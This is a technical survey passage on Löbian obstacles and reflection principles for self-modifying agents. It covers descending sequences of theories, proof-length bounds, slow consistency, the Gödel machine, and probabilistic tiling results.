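The infinite stages also depend on how a formula describes the ordinals. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) discusses an example that Alan Turing found when repeatedly adding consistency statements to PA. For every true Π1 sentence, some description of the ordinal ω + 1 leads to a proof of that sentence. The information that the sentence is true comes from the description of the ordinal, not from the consistency statements. So a larger ordinal does not by itself make the starting theory more informative.

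### What trust costs in symbols

The entries in the table below come from the speed-up theorems, not from the papers on agents. The assumptions are that T is PA and that there is at least one action that T can prove is not good.

| What the parent accepts | Theory it needs | Length of its proof |
|---|---|---|
| one given T-proof p | T | at most a fixed power of the length of p |
| every T-proof of at most n symbols | T | more than n^ε, and at most a fixed power of n |
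| every T-proof | T+1 | fixed |

For a given p, T proves "if p codes a T-proof of Good(b), then Good(b)", as in the first step of Łełyk and Nicolai's argument for reflection. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the sentence concerns only one candidate proof. But the parent must be present when the successor finds p, and must prove another such sentence for each new proof.

The parent can instead accept in advance all T-proofs of at most n symbols. T can prove that such proofs have true conclusions by using partial truth definitions, as in Pudlák's short proofs of Con_T(n). The lower bound on the length of this proof comes from the one for bounded consistency statements. Let b be an action for which T proves "not Good(b)". Any contradiction in T leads to a slightly longer proof of Good(b), so if T proves that all proofs of at most n symbols have true conclusions, it can also prove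 that T has no contradiction up to a length slightly below n.

This allows a successor with the same theory, as long as it ignores proofs longer than n symbols. The successor can approve another such agent only if its own proof of the bounded statement fits within n symbols. Even Pudlák's sharpest bounds do not determine whether that proof is short enough.

In T+1, one instance of the reflection schema covers every T-proof, however long. An instance that covers proofs in T+n has to name T+n, which adds a number of symbols proportional to log n.

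### What each descent loses

This short proof requires the successor to use a weaker theory. T+n does not prove Con(T+n) or Trust(T+n), which are theorems of T+(n+1). If T is PA, the last step, from PA+1 to PA, also loses Goodstein's theorem. Other theorems remain provable but need longer proofs. T+(n+1) is a proper extension of T+n, so by the corollary of the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem, no computable function of the proof lengths in T+(n+1) bounds those in T+n. The successor may never need the affected theorems for its task.

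The parent can reduce the loss by handing over theorems. Suppose that it has proved φ in T+1, and gives the successor the theory T + φ:

1. If T + φ proves Good(b), then T proves "if φ, then Good(b)".
2. By reflection for T, if φ is true, then Good(b).
3. The parent has proved φ, so Good(b).

The extra proof length is the length of the parent's proof of φ. The successor can inherit any finite number of the parent's theorems in this way, but not all the reflection axioms of T+1, since T+1 would then prove Trust(T+1).

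Trust(T) is a single sentence, so the parent can include it in the successor's theory too. That gives the successor T + Trust(T), which is enough to approve a further agent that uses T. For longer chains, let R(0) be Trust(T), and let R(k + 1) be Trust(T + R(k)). If T contains PA, then T+1 proves "for every k, R(k)" by induction, using the three steps above. An agent that uses T+1 can therefore choose any k and build a successor that uses T + R(k). That successor can build one that uses T + R(k − 1), and so on down to T.

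So a single level of the hierarchy supports chains of any finite length. A larger k lengthens the first approval only by a number of symbols proportional to log k. The limit of seven successors for T+7 applies only if each parent gives up an entire level of reflection. But the chain still ends at a point the first agent fixes when it chooses k, and each theory in the chain is weaker than the one before.

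### Counting upwards

An infinite chain would need theories T₀, T₁, T₂, and so on, each proving the reflection schema for the next. One might try to define Tₙ as PA plus the reflection schema for Tₙ₊₁. This definition is circular, but Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a theorem by Will Sawin, with contributions from Fallenstein, that such a definition determines the theorems of every Tₙ. But all the theories it defines are inconsistent. If Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1, then PA proves that it does, and the reflection axiom gives 0 = 1 in Tₙ. A chain of inconsistent theories therefore satisfies the definition, and by Sawin's theorem no other chain does.

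Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a consistent sequence in which every theory proves the reflection schema for the next. Albert Visser had already constructed one in 1988. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) presents a version in which Tₙ has the reflection schema for Tₙ₊₁ only on the condition that no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, a calculation verifies the condition for each n. The sequence avoids the inconsistency because no theory in it can prove the condition for all n at once.

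These theories are consistent but unsound. Over PA, every one of them proves the false sentence that ZF is inconsistent. To see why, let Uₙ be Tₙ + Con(ZF):

1. Con(ZF) implies the condition for every n, so Uₙ proves the reflection schema for Tₙ₊₁. It also has the axiom Con(ZF), so it proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA can verify this for all n at once.
2. Suppose that PA proves "every Uₙ is inconsistent". Then each Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. By line 1 it also proves the opposite, so every Uₙ is inconsistent.
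3. PA can carry out line 2, so by Löb's theorem it proves that every Uₙ is inconsistent.
4. PA is sound, so Tₙ + Con(ZF) really is inconsistent, which means that Tₙ proves not-Con(ZF).

Lines 2 and 3 work for any computable sequence of theories containing PA. If PA proves that each theory in the sequence proves the consistency of the next, none of the theories is consistent. Łełyk and Walsh credit this theorem to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay.

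### One theory for a variable number of steps

Benja Fallenstein proposed another approach in a 2012 blog post, *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, under the name "parametric polymorphism". It uses the same theory in every generation. The theory is PA with a new constant K and, for every sentence C, the axiom

if K > 0 and this theory proves C, then C holds with K − 1 in place of K.

The axioms are true whatever number K stands for. If K is 0, they are vacuously true. If they are true when K is n, then every theorem C is true when K is n, which is what the axioms state when K is n + 1.

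A program is safe for K steps if no chain of at most K approvals starting with it leads to disaster. An agent approves a successor if the theory proves that the successor is safe for K steps. If the successor uses the same rule, anything it approves is provably safe for K steps and therefore, by the axiom, safe for K − 1 steps. Adding the successor's own step shows that the successor is safe for K steps. Since K can stand for any number, the agents are safe for every finite number of steps.

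The post reports a gap in this argument. The agent must reason about every program its successor might approve, but the axioms as first stated applied only to sentences without variables. Allowing variables in C does not affect the proof that the axioms are true.

Löb's theorem does not apply because the theory cannot prove K > 0. For a sentence C that does not mention K, the theory therefore proves only "if K > 0 and C is provable, then C". This also restricts the goals to what happens within K steps.

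The argument is the same in every generation, so its length does not grow. But the theory does not shorten proofs of ordinary sentences much. If a sentence does not mention K, one can replace K with 0 throughout its proof. Every new axiom then begins "if 0 > 0", which makes it easy to prove in PA, so the sentence has a PA proof that is at most polynomially longer.

### A sequence of sound theories

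At a workshop in December 2013, Fallenstein and Paul Christiano constructed a sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines Tₙ as PA with one extra axiom:

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Con(Tₙ₊₁).

If ZFC is consistent, PA can check that n does not code such a proof, so Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). The argument that T₀ is consistent starts inside ZFC:

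1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction. The condition in the axiom of Tₙ is then false, so Tₙ has the same theorems as PA.
2. It follows that Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA + Con(PA), Tₙ₋₂ to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on down to T₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent.
3. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". Equivalently, it proves "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
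4. Now suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC can verify this, so by line 3 it proves its own consistency, which means that ZFC is inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The other theories are also consistent, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that it is inconsistent and Con(Tₙ₊₁), which is a contradiction. The extra axioms are therefore true, and all the theories are sound.

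In each generation, the agent has to check one more number. The number of symbols needed to check whether n codes a contradiction is polynomial in the number of digits of n. The rest of the proof that the next theory is consistent has a fixed length, apart from the numeral for n. Even in generation 10^100, the agent has to check a string of only 333 binary digits.

If ZFC were inconsistent, the chain would end at the first n that codes a contradiction. By lines 1 and 2, the theories up to that point would still be sound. The chain would also be long, because the number that codes a contradiction is exponential in the contradiction's length.

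The theories still get weaker, since Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ does and also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). Each step down therefore lengthens some proofs by more than any computable bound. But every theory in the sequence remains stronger than PA, because it proves Con(PA), Con(PA + Con(PA)) and so on through all the finite stages. Fallenstein conjectured that all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal as PA, a common measure of a theory's strength. They at least have the same provably total functions as PA, since each extra axiom is equivalent to a Π1 sentence.

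The main restriction is that the goal statement Good(b) must be Π1, because Con(Tₙ₊₁) gives reflection only for Π1 sentences. Fallenstein's example is the goal of not destroying the world. If the world is computable, one can state this goal as "for every t, the world is not destroyed before time t". "Someone will eventually press the button" is not a Π1 sentence, so the argument behind the procrastination paradox fails.

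Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that compare total rewards, if later rewards count for less and the discounted sums are computable. They express "b is at least as good as the default" as a Π1 sentence that compares finite stretches of time. For all times s and t, the reward from b up to s, plus the largest reward still possible after s, must be at least the reward from the default up to t.

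### Which goals allow an infinite chain?

More demanding goals require the parent to trust the successor's theory on more complicated sentences. A theory is Σ2-sound if every sentence it proves of the form "for some x, for every y, a checkable condition holds" is true.

| Example of a goal | What each theory must prove about the next | Is there an infinite computable sequence? | Cost of the n-th step |
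|---|---|---|---|
| The world is never destroyed. | It is consistent. | yes | polynomial in the digits of n |
| Someone eventually presses the button. | It is Σ1-sound. | yes | no bound that the base theory proves total |
| After some time, no more errors occur. | It is Σ2-sound. | no | – |

The theories in each sequence must themselves have the property that they prove of the next. The base theory is a sound theory that all of them contain, such as PA. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, proved the negative result. Let D be the sentence "there is a computable sequence of Σ2-sound theories containing the base theory, each of which proves that the next is Σ2-sound". The base theory refutes D:

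1. Work in the base theory plus D, and let T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on be such a sequence. Since T₀ is Σ2-sound, it is consistent with every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that a checkable condition holds".
2. "Every later theory proves that the one after it is Σ2-sound" has this form, because it states that for every n there is a certain proof.
3. T₀ also proves that T₁ is Σ2-sound. So T₀ is consistent with the claim that T₁, T₂ and so on form a sequence of the required kind, and therefore with D.
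4. The base theory plus D has now proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent.

If the theories are only Σ1-sound, T₀ may be inconsistent with the sentence in line 2. Łełyk and Walsh cite Pakhomov and Walsh for an infinite computable sequence of such theories.

The same argument shows that the proofs in such a sequence must be very long, assuming that a program can check proofs in all the theories quickly. Suppose that the base theory could prove some function h total, and that for every n, Tₙ could prove in at most h(n) symbols that Tₙ₊₁ is Σ1-sound. Then the sentence in line 2 would be a Π1 sentence, because one could test it for each n by searching all proofs of up to h(n) symbols. A Σ1-sound theory is consistent with every true Π1 sentence, so the rest of the argument would rule out the sequence. Therefore, if the theories contain PA, no function that PA proves total can bound the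 lengths of these proofs for all n. This includes the tower function and Ackermann's function.

These long proofs also prevent endless procrastination. If a Σ1-sound theory proves that someone will press the button, then someone will. Suppose each agent presses the button unless it finds a proof that it can wait. Then some agent in the chain must find no such proof and press the button.

Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov asked whether the negative result also holds for sequences that no program can compute. Łełyk and Walsh showed that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence. A Π1 formula that describes each theory's axioms directly can define an infinite sequence of Σ2-sound theories, each proving that the next is Σ2-sound. A program can then recognise sentences that are not axioms of Tₙ, but cannot list the ones that are. If the formula instead gives a program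 for each theory, and each theory uses this formula to identify the next, no Σ2 formula can define such a sequence, but the negation of a Σ2 formula can. Neither kind of sequence helps an agent that has to compute which theory its successor should use.

Under still stronger requirements, even noncomputable sequences of theories must end. Pakhomov and Walsh consider extensions of ACA0 whose Π¹₁ theorems are all true. No infinite sequence of these theories has each one proving that the next has this property. One can therefore assign each theory an ordinal that decreases at every step, as it does going down the hierarchy T, T+1, T+2.

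Walsh notes that all known infinite descending sequences, even for consistency alone, use self-reference or other artificial devices. The theories mathematicians use appear to be well-ordered by consistency strength, so a descending chain of them would be finite. Proving this for all natural theories would require a precise definition of "natural", which nobody has.

Later research on tiling also considers agents that do not need proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not stop agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. But Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system by Christiano and others leads to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

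## When should a bounded agent adopt a stronger theory?

An agent can strengthen its own theory instead of choosing one for a successor. If it can write only proofs of limited length, a new axiom may let it prove theorems that have only enormously long proofs in its present theory. The risk of adding the axiom depends on the axiom itself and on what the agent does with the conclusions.

### A fixed limit on proof length

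Suppose an agent uses PA, can write proofs of at most 10^12 symbols, and wants to prove the bounded consistency statement Con_PA(10^100). Pudlák's sharper lower bound implies that every PA proof of this statement has at least 10^94 symbols, up to a constant factor. The agent could add Con(PA), the reflection rule, or an unrelated axiom α, such as the twin prime conjecture.

| What the agent uses | Proof of Con_PA(10^100) | New theorems | Consistent if |
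|---|---|---|---|
| PA | around 10^94 symbols or more | – | PA does not prove 0 = 1 |
| PA + Con(PA) | a fixed part plus a few hundred digits | many, including Con(PA) | PA does not prove not-Con(PA) |
| PA with one use of the reflection rule | a fixed part plus a few hundred digits | none, if PA is Σ1-sound | PA does not prove not-Con(PA) |
| PA + α | no guarantee that it is shorter | α and whatever follows from it | PA does not prove not-α |

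Adding Con(PA) to PA carries the same risk of contradiction as a single use of the rule. Adding Con(PA) leads to a contradiction exactly when PA proves not-Con(PA), which is the sentence Pr(0 = 1). If PA proves that sentence, the rule derives 0 = 1. Conversely, if the rule gives sentences that together imply 0 = 1, PA can combine their provability statements into a proof of Pr(0 = 1).

Using the rule twice can achieve more than Con(PA). An earlier example was a sentence A for which PA proves "A if and only if Pr(A) has no PA-proof of fewer than N symbols". PA has a short proof of Pr(Pr(A)), so two uses of the rule give A. If PA is Σ1-sound, PA + Con(PA) has no short proof of A:

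1. If it had one, PA would have a short proof of "if Con(PA), then A".
2. PA has a short proof of "if A, then Pr(A)", because PA can prove A by checking strings whenever A is true.
3. PA also has a short proof of "if not Con(PA), then Pr(A)", because an inconsistent theory proves everything.
4. Together these would give a short proof of Pr(A), but Pr(A) has none.

The second use also adds risk. It is safe exactly when PA does not prove Pr(Pr(0 = 1)), which is also the condition for safely adding the consistency of PA + Con(PA) as an axiom.

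The unrelated axiom α gives two-line proofs of sentences of the form "α or φ", but there is little reason to expect it to shorten the proof of Con_PA(10^100). If PA + α and PA + not-α both had short proofs of a sentence, the two could be combined into a short proof by cases in PA. So at most one of α and not-α can make the proof of a given sentence much shorter. An agent with no view on whether α is true has no more reason to expect help from α than from its negation.

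### How much trust does a goal require?

An agent can use some conclusions of a stronger theory without trusting the theory, because it can check them itself. For example, if the theory suggests a factor of a large number, the agent can check the suggestion by division, even if the theory is inconsistent. The agent can also use the stronger theory to look for a proof in its old theory, but this does not help when every proof in the old theory is too long to write.

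If the new theory S is consistent and contains Q, then any Π1 goal it proves, such as "this program never deletes the file", is true. If the goal were false, S would refute it by calculating with a counterexample, so a consistent S could not also prove it.

A bounded agent does not need S to be consistent. Suppose that its proof has 10^12 symbols and that S has no contradiction of up to 10^13 symbols. Any counterexample that could be verified in S in fewer than about 9 × 10^12 symbols would combine with the proof to give a contradiction within that limit. The file is therefore safe for as long as the program's steps can be traced in a calculation of that size, even if S has a longer contradiction.

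Other goals require more, as the table shows. PA + not-Con(PA), a consistent theory with a false axiom, is enough for some of these goals.

| Conclusion | What the new theory must be | Is PA + not-Con(PA) good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| This number is a factor of that one. | anything, since the agent can check | yes |
| The program never deletes the file. | consistent | yes |
| The program eventually halts. | Σ1-sound | no |
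| Every request eventually gets an answer. | Σ1-sound | no |
| After some time, the program makes no more errors. | Σ2-sound | no |

Σ1-soundness is enough for requests because the theory proves a separate Σ1 sentence about each one. PA + not-Con(PA) is unreliable about halting because it proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will find one. An agent that believed this could wait forever for the program to halt.

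An agent with only Π1 goals could adopt not-Con(PA) without reaching a false conclusion about those goals. It would gain little, since a computable function bounds the savings on Π1 theorems of PA. It also could not add the consistency of its new theory without contradiction.

Whether adding Con(T) requires extra trust depends on how the agent already uses T. If it relies on T's proofs that programs halt, it already assumes that T is Σ1-sound, and T + Con(T) is then Σ1-sound too. The same argument works for Σ2-soundness. But an agent that relies on T only for Π1 goals assumes only that T is consistent. For this agent, adding Con(T) is an extra risk, because a consistent theory can prove its own inconsistency.

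### Checking the new theory up to a given length

T cannot prove that T + Con(T) is consistent, because it would then also prove Con(T). But the agent can try to prove in T that T + Con(T) has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. If it succeeds, it can rely on the new theory's proofs of Π1 sentences, provided they are somewhat shorter than n symbols.

The answer depends on how large n can be. A sixteen-character alphabet gives about 10^12 strings of ten symbols, so a proof of 10^12 symbols that used just one symbol per string could rule out only contradictions of up to ten symbols. If contradictions of up to n symbols could be ruled out by a proof of length n², the agent could reach n = 1,000,000 with a proof of the same length.

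PA and many other theories T have polynomially long proofs of their own bounded consistency. Pudlák conjectured that T has no polynomially long proofs of the bounded consistency of T + Con(T). Any proof of a contradiction in T is also a proof in T + Con(T), so the n^ε lower bound still applies, but nobody has proved a superpolynomial one.

Proving the conjecture would be very difficult because, as Freund and Pakhomov note, it would imply NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP. NP ≠ coNP means that no system of quickly checkable certificates has short certificates for all true statements of the form "no string of this length passes this quick test". Bounded consistency statements have this form. Pudlák says there is no formal evidence for such conjectures, and bases them partly on the expectation that basic theorems of proof theory have versions with bounds on proof length. He also says researchers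 in the field think his main conjectures are probably true.

### Slow consistency

Freund and Pakhomov found a weaker axiom that PA can check efficiently. Any contradiction in PA uses finitely many induction axioms, so Con(PA) is equivalent to "for every x, IΣ_x is consistent", where IΣ_x limits induction to x alternating blocks of quantifiers. The slow consistency statement, which Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann introduced in 2013, adds a condition:

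for every x, if F_ε0(x) exists, then IΣ_x is consistent.

The function F_ε0 has a value for every x, so the condition always holds, but PA cannot prove this. PA does not prove slow consistency, and PA with slow consistency does not prove Con(PA). Reaching the strength of Con(PA) requires adding slow consistency repeatedly, through ε0 stages.

Freund and Pakhomov show that PA has polynomially long proofs that PA with slow consistency has no contradiction of at most n symbols:

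1. PA proves that, for every x, if F_ε0(x) exists, then PA with slow consistency has no contradiction of at most x symbols.
2. For each n, PA has a proof that F_ε0(n) exists, with length polynomial in n. The proof uses Gentzen's method for induction along ordinals, with the formulas kept short in the same way as for Solovay's cuts.
3. Substituting n in line 1 gives the result.

This method cannot refute Pudlák's conjecture for PA. Suppose PA could prove line 1 with Con(PA) in place of slow consistency. PA also proves that, for every n, PA proves that F_ε0(n) exists. PA would therefore prove that, for every n, PA proves that PA + Con(PA) has no contradiction of at most n symbols. These bounded statements are Π1, so Con(PA) would imply that they are all true. PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency.

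Slow consistency is easier to check, but it doesn't obviously help prove Con_PA(10^100). A PA-proof of n symbols can use induction for formulas with nearly n/2 quantifiers. To rule out contradictions among such proofs directly, the agent would need to know that F_ε0 has a value at about 5 × 10^99, and Freund and Pakhomov's proof of this has at least that many steps.

### Which extensions can an agent check cheaply?

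Monroe says that T simulates T + φ if T has polynomially long proofs of the bounded consistency of T + φ. Monroe shows that this holds if T simulates itself and a weak theory of polynomial-time computation proves "if T is consistent, then T + φ is consistent". The weak theory cannot in general prove that exponentially long strings exist. So if it proves that every contradiction in T + φ leads to one in T, the second is at most polynomially longer than the first.

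False axioms can pass this test. Any contradiction in PA + not-Con(PA) gives a PA-proof of Con(PA), which leads to a contradiction in PA that is at most polynomially longer. PA therefore has polynomially long proofs of the bounded consistency of PA + not-Con(PA). If Pudlák's conjecture is right, PA has no such proofs for PA + Con(PA), so the false axiom is easier to check than the true one. Monroe also shows that the conjecture would rule out simulation of T + φ whenever T + φ proves Con(T), as happens when a reflection schema is added.

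The first version of Monroe's paper proposed that a sound theory T with finitely many axioms simulates T + φ, for a true sentence φ, exactly when elementary arithmetic proves that T + φ is consistent if T is. The revised paper refutes this criterion with a self-referential construction by Pavel Hrubeš, which produces true Π1 axioms that T can check efficiently even though elementary arithmetic does not prove that adding them preserves consistency. No general criterion has replaced it.

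Monroe found a standard family of difficult cases. The Busy Beaver number BB(k) is the longest time a halting machine with k states can run from a blank tape. If T fails to simulate T + φ for some true φ, then for every large enough k, T also fails to simulate a weak theory with exponentiation and an axiom giving the value of BB(k). For large k, that value determines whether a machine searching for a contradiction in T + φ will halt. The weak theory therefore proves that T + φ is consistent, so an efficient check of the weak theory would give an efficient check of T + φ.

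### Finding short proofs

An agent also has to find the short proof, so how much a shorter proof helps depends on how the agent searches. If it searches every string, shortening the proof by ten symbols reduces the number of candidates by a factor of about 10^12. If its search method took time proportional to the square of the proof's length, a proof a tenth as long would take a hundredth of the time to find.

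In his 1956 letter to von Neumann, Gödel considered what such a fast method would mean. One could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof of n symbols, "it makes no sense to think more about the problem". A machine could then replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, except, as Gödel noted in a footnote, for setting up the axioms. An agent with a fast search method would still have to decide whether to adopt Con(T).

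Gödel also stated that the search must take at least a constant multiple of n steps. Buss published a proof in 1995, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine M decides whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols, and takes fewer than δn steps, where δ is a small fixed number.
2. Let F be a formula stating that M does not accept F within δn steps.
3. If M accepts F in that time, F is false. But M's answer means that F has a proof, so F must be true.
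4. If M does not accept F in that time, F is true, and it has a proof of at most n symbols. M should therefore have accepted it.

The difficult step is line 4, which must show that the proof is short enough. A simple record of the computation would take about n² symbols, so Buss divides the machine's tapes into blocks and records their contents only from time to time. For machines that are allowed to guess, he obtains a lower bound of about n/log n.

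These bounds leave open everything between linear and exponential time. Buss argues against Gödel's optimism by assuming that discovering mathematics is inherently difficult for people and machines, even working together, and that some of this difficulty lies in deciding whether a proof of moderate length exists. If both assumptions hold, no method can feasibly answer all such questions. The first assumption is a judgement about mathematics, not a theorem, and the conclusion rules out only methods that work reliably for every formula. A program could fail on some formulas and still find most of the proofs an agent needs.

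### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives the self-rewriting Gödel machine a method for its task, a proof searcher, and axioms about its hardware, code, environment and utility function. Before each rewrite, the machine must prove that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search, which might find a better rewrite later. From this, Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent.

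The initial searcher runs many proof-generating programs and gives shorter ones more time. If some program finds proofs quickly, the searcher takes at most a constant factor longer, but that factor can be enormous. For a program of 100 instructions, each chosen from two possibilities, the factor is about 2^100, or roughly 10^30. The machine may later rewrite its searcher to reduce this factor, but it must first find a proof that justifies the rewrite.

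Schmidhuber allows the machine to change its axioms, and gives the example of adding theorems it can derive from the original ones. Adding such a theorem shortens each proof by at most the length of the theorem's own derivation. Adding Con(T) could shorten proofs much more, but the machine cannot derive Con(T) from T.

Schmidhuber accepts that the Gödel machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove useful, and says that in such cases humans "cannot do much either". But people accept Con(PA) without a proof in PA, for the kinds of reasons that philosophers discuss under the name "implicit commitment". The machine has no procedure for acting on such reasons.

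### Do agents need proofs?

Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is an unrealistic way to reason about the physical world, but they give two reasons for studying agents that rely on it. First, logic is a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's source code, especially when an agent needs very high confidence. Second, they expect similar problems of self-reference to arise even without proofs. *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes their later work on how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself.

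Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a reflection principle in HOL that lets one copy of the logic rely on proofs in an inner copy. A strong axiom of set theory justifies this step, but the inner copy cannot use the same axiom to justify a further reflection step. They therefore added a way to reflect several times, intended for systems that replace themselves while preserving a safety property. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues for programs that must supply a proof with each change to themselves, and thinks progress in verification and large language models makes the idea worth revisiting.

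An agent that reasons with probabilities can assign a probability to an axiom instead of accepting or rejecting it. Suppose it trusts T completely and finds a short proof of φ in T + α. It can turn this into a T-proof of "if α, then φ", so φ must be at least as probable as α. If the agent gives Con(T) a probability of 99.9%, everything it derives from Con(T) is at least 99.9% probable. If it considers an axiom very improbable, a proof of φ from that axiom gives it almost no reason to believe φ, however short the proof is.

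Demski and colleagues sketch theorems about when agents that maximise expected utility have no reason to modify themselves. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If results depend only on outward behaviour, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could behave the same way unmodified. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes no later decisions that it would have to trust.

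Their main theorem is about a version that chooses each response separately. The agent does not know what it will choose later, only that the choice will maximise expected utility. The theorem assumes, among other things, that each self-modification changes just one response and that the agent expects its separate choices to fit together. It also assumes that the agent values its future best choice at least as highly as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption is strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

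The theorem avoids Löb's theorem, but it puts no limit on the computation needed to find these expected utilities, so it cannot determine how much a shorter proof is worth. Demski and colleagues propose starting from logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them as it computes longer. Its early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, which is a problem for an agent that relies on its earliest beliefs. They suggest further conditions that might solve this, but have not yet proved a theorem for agents with limited computation.
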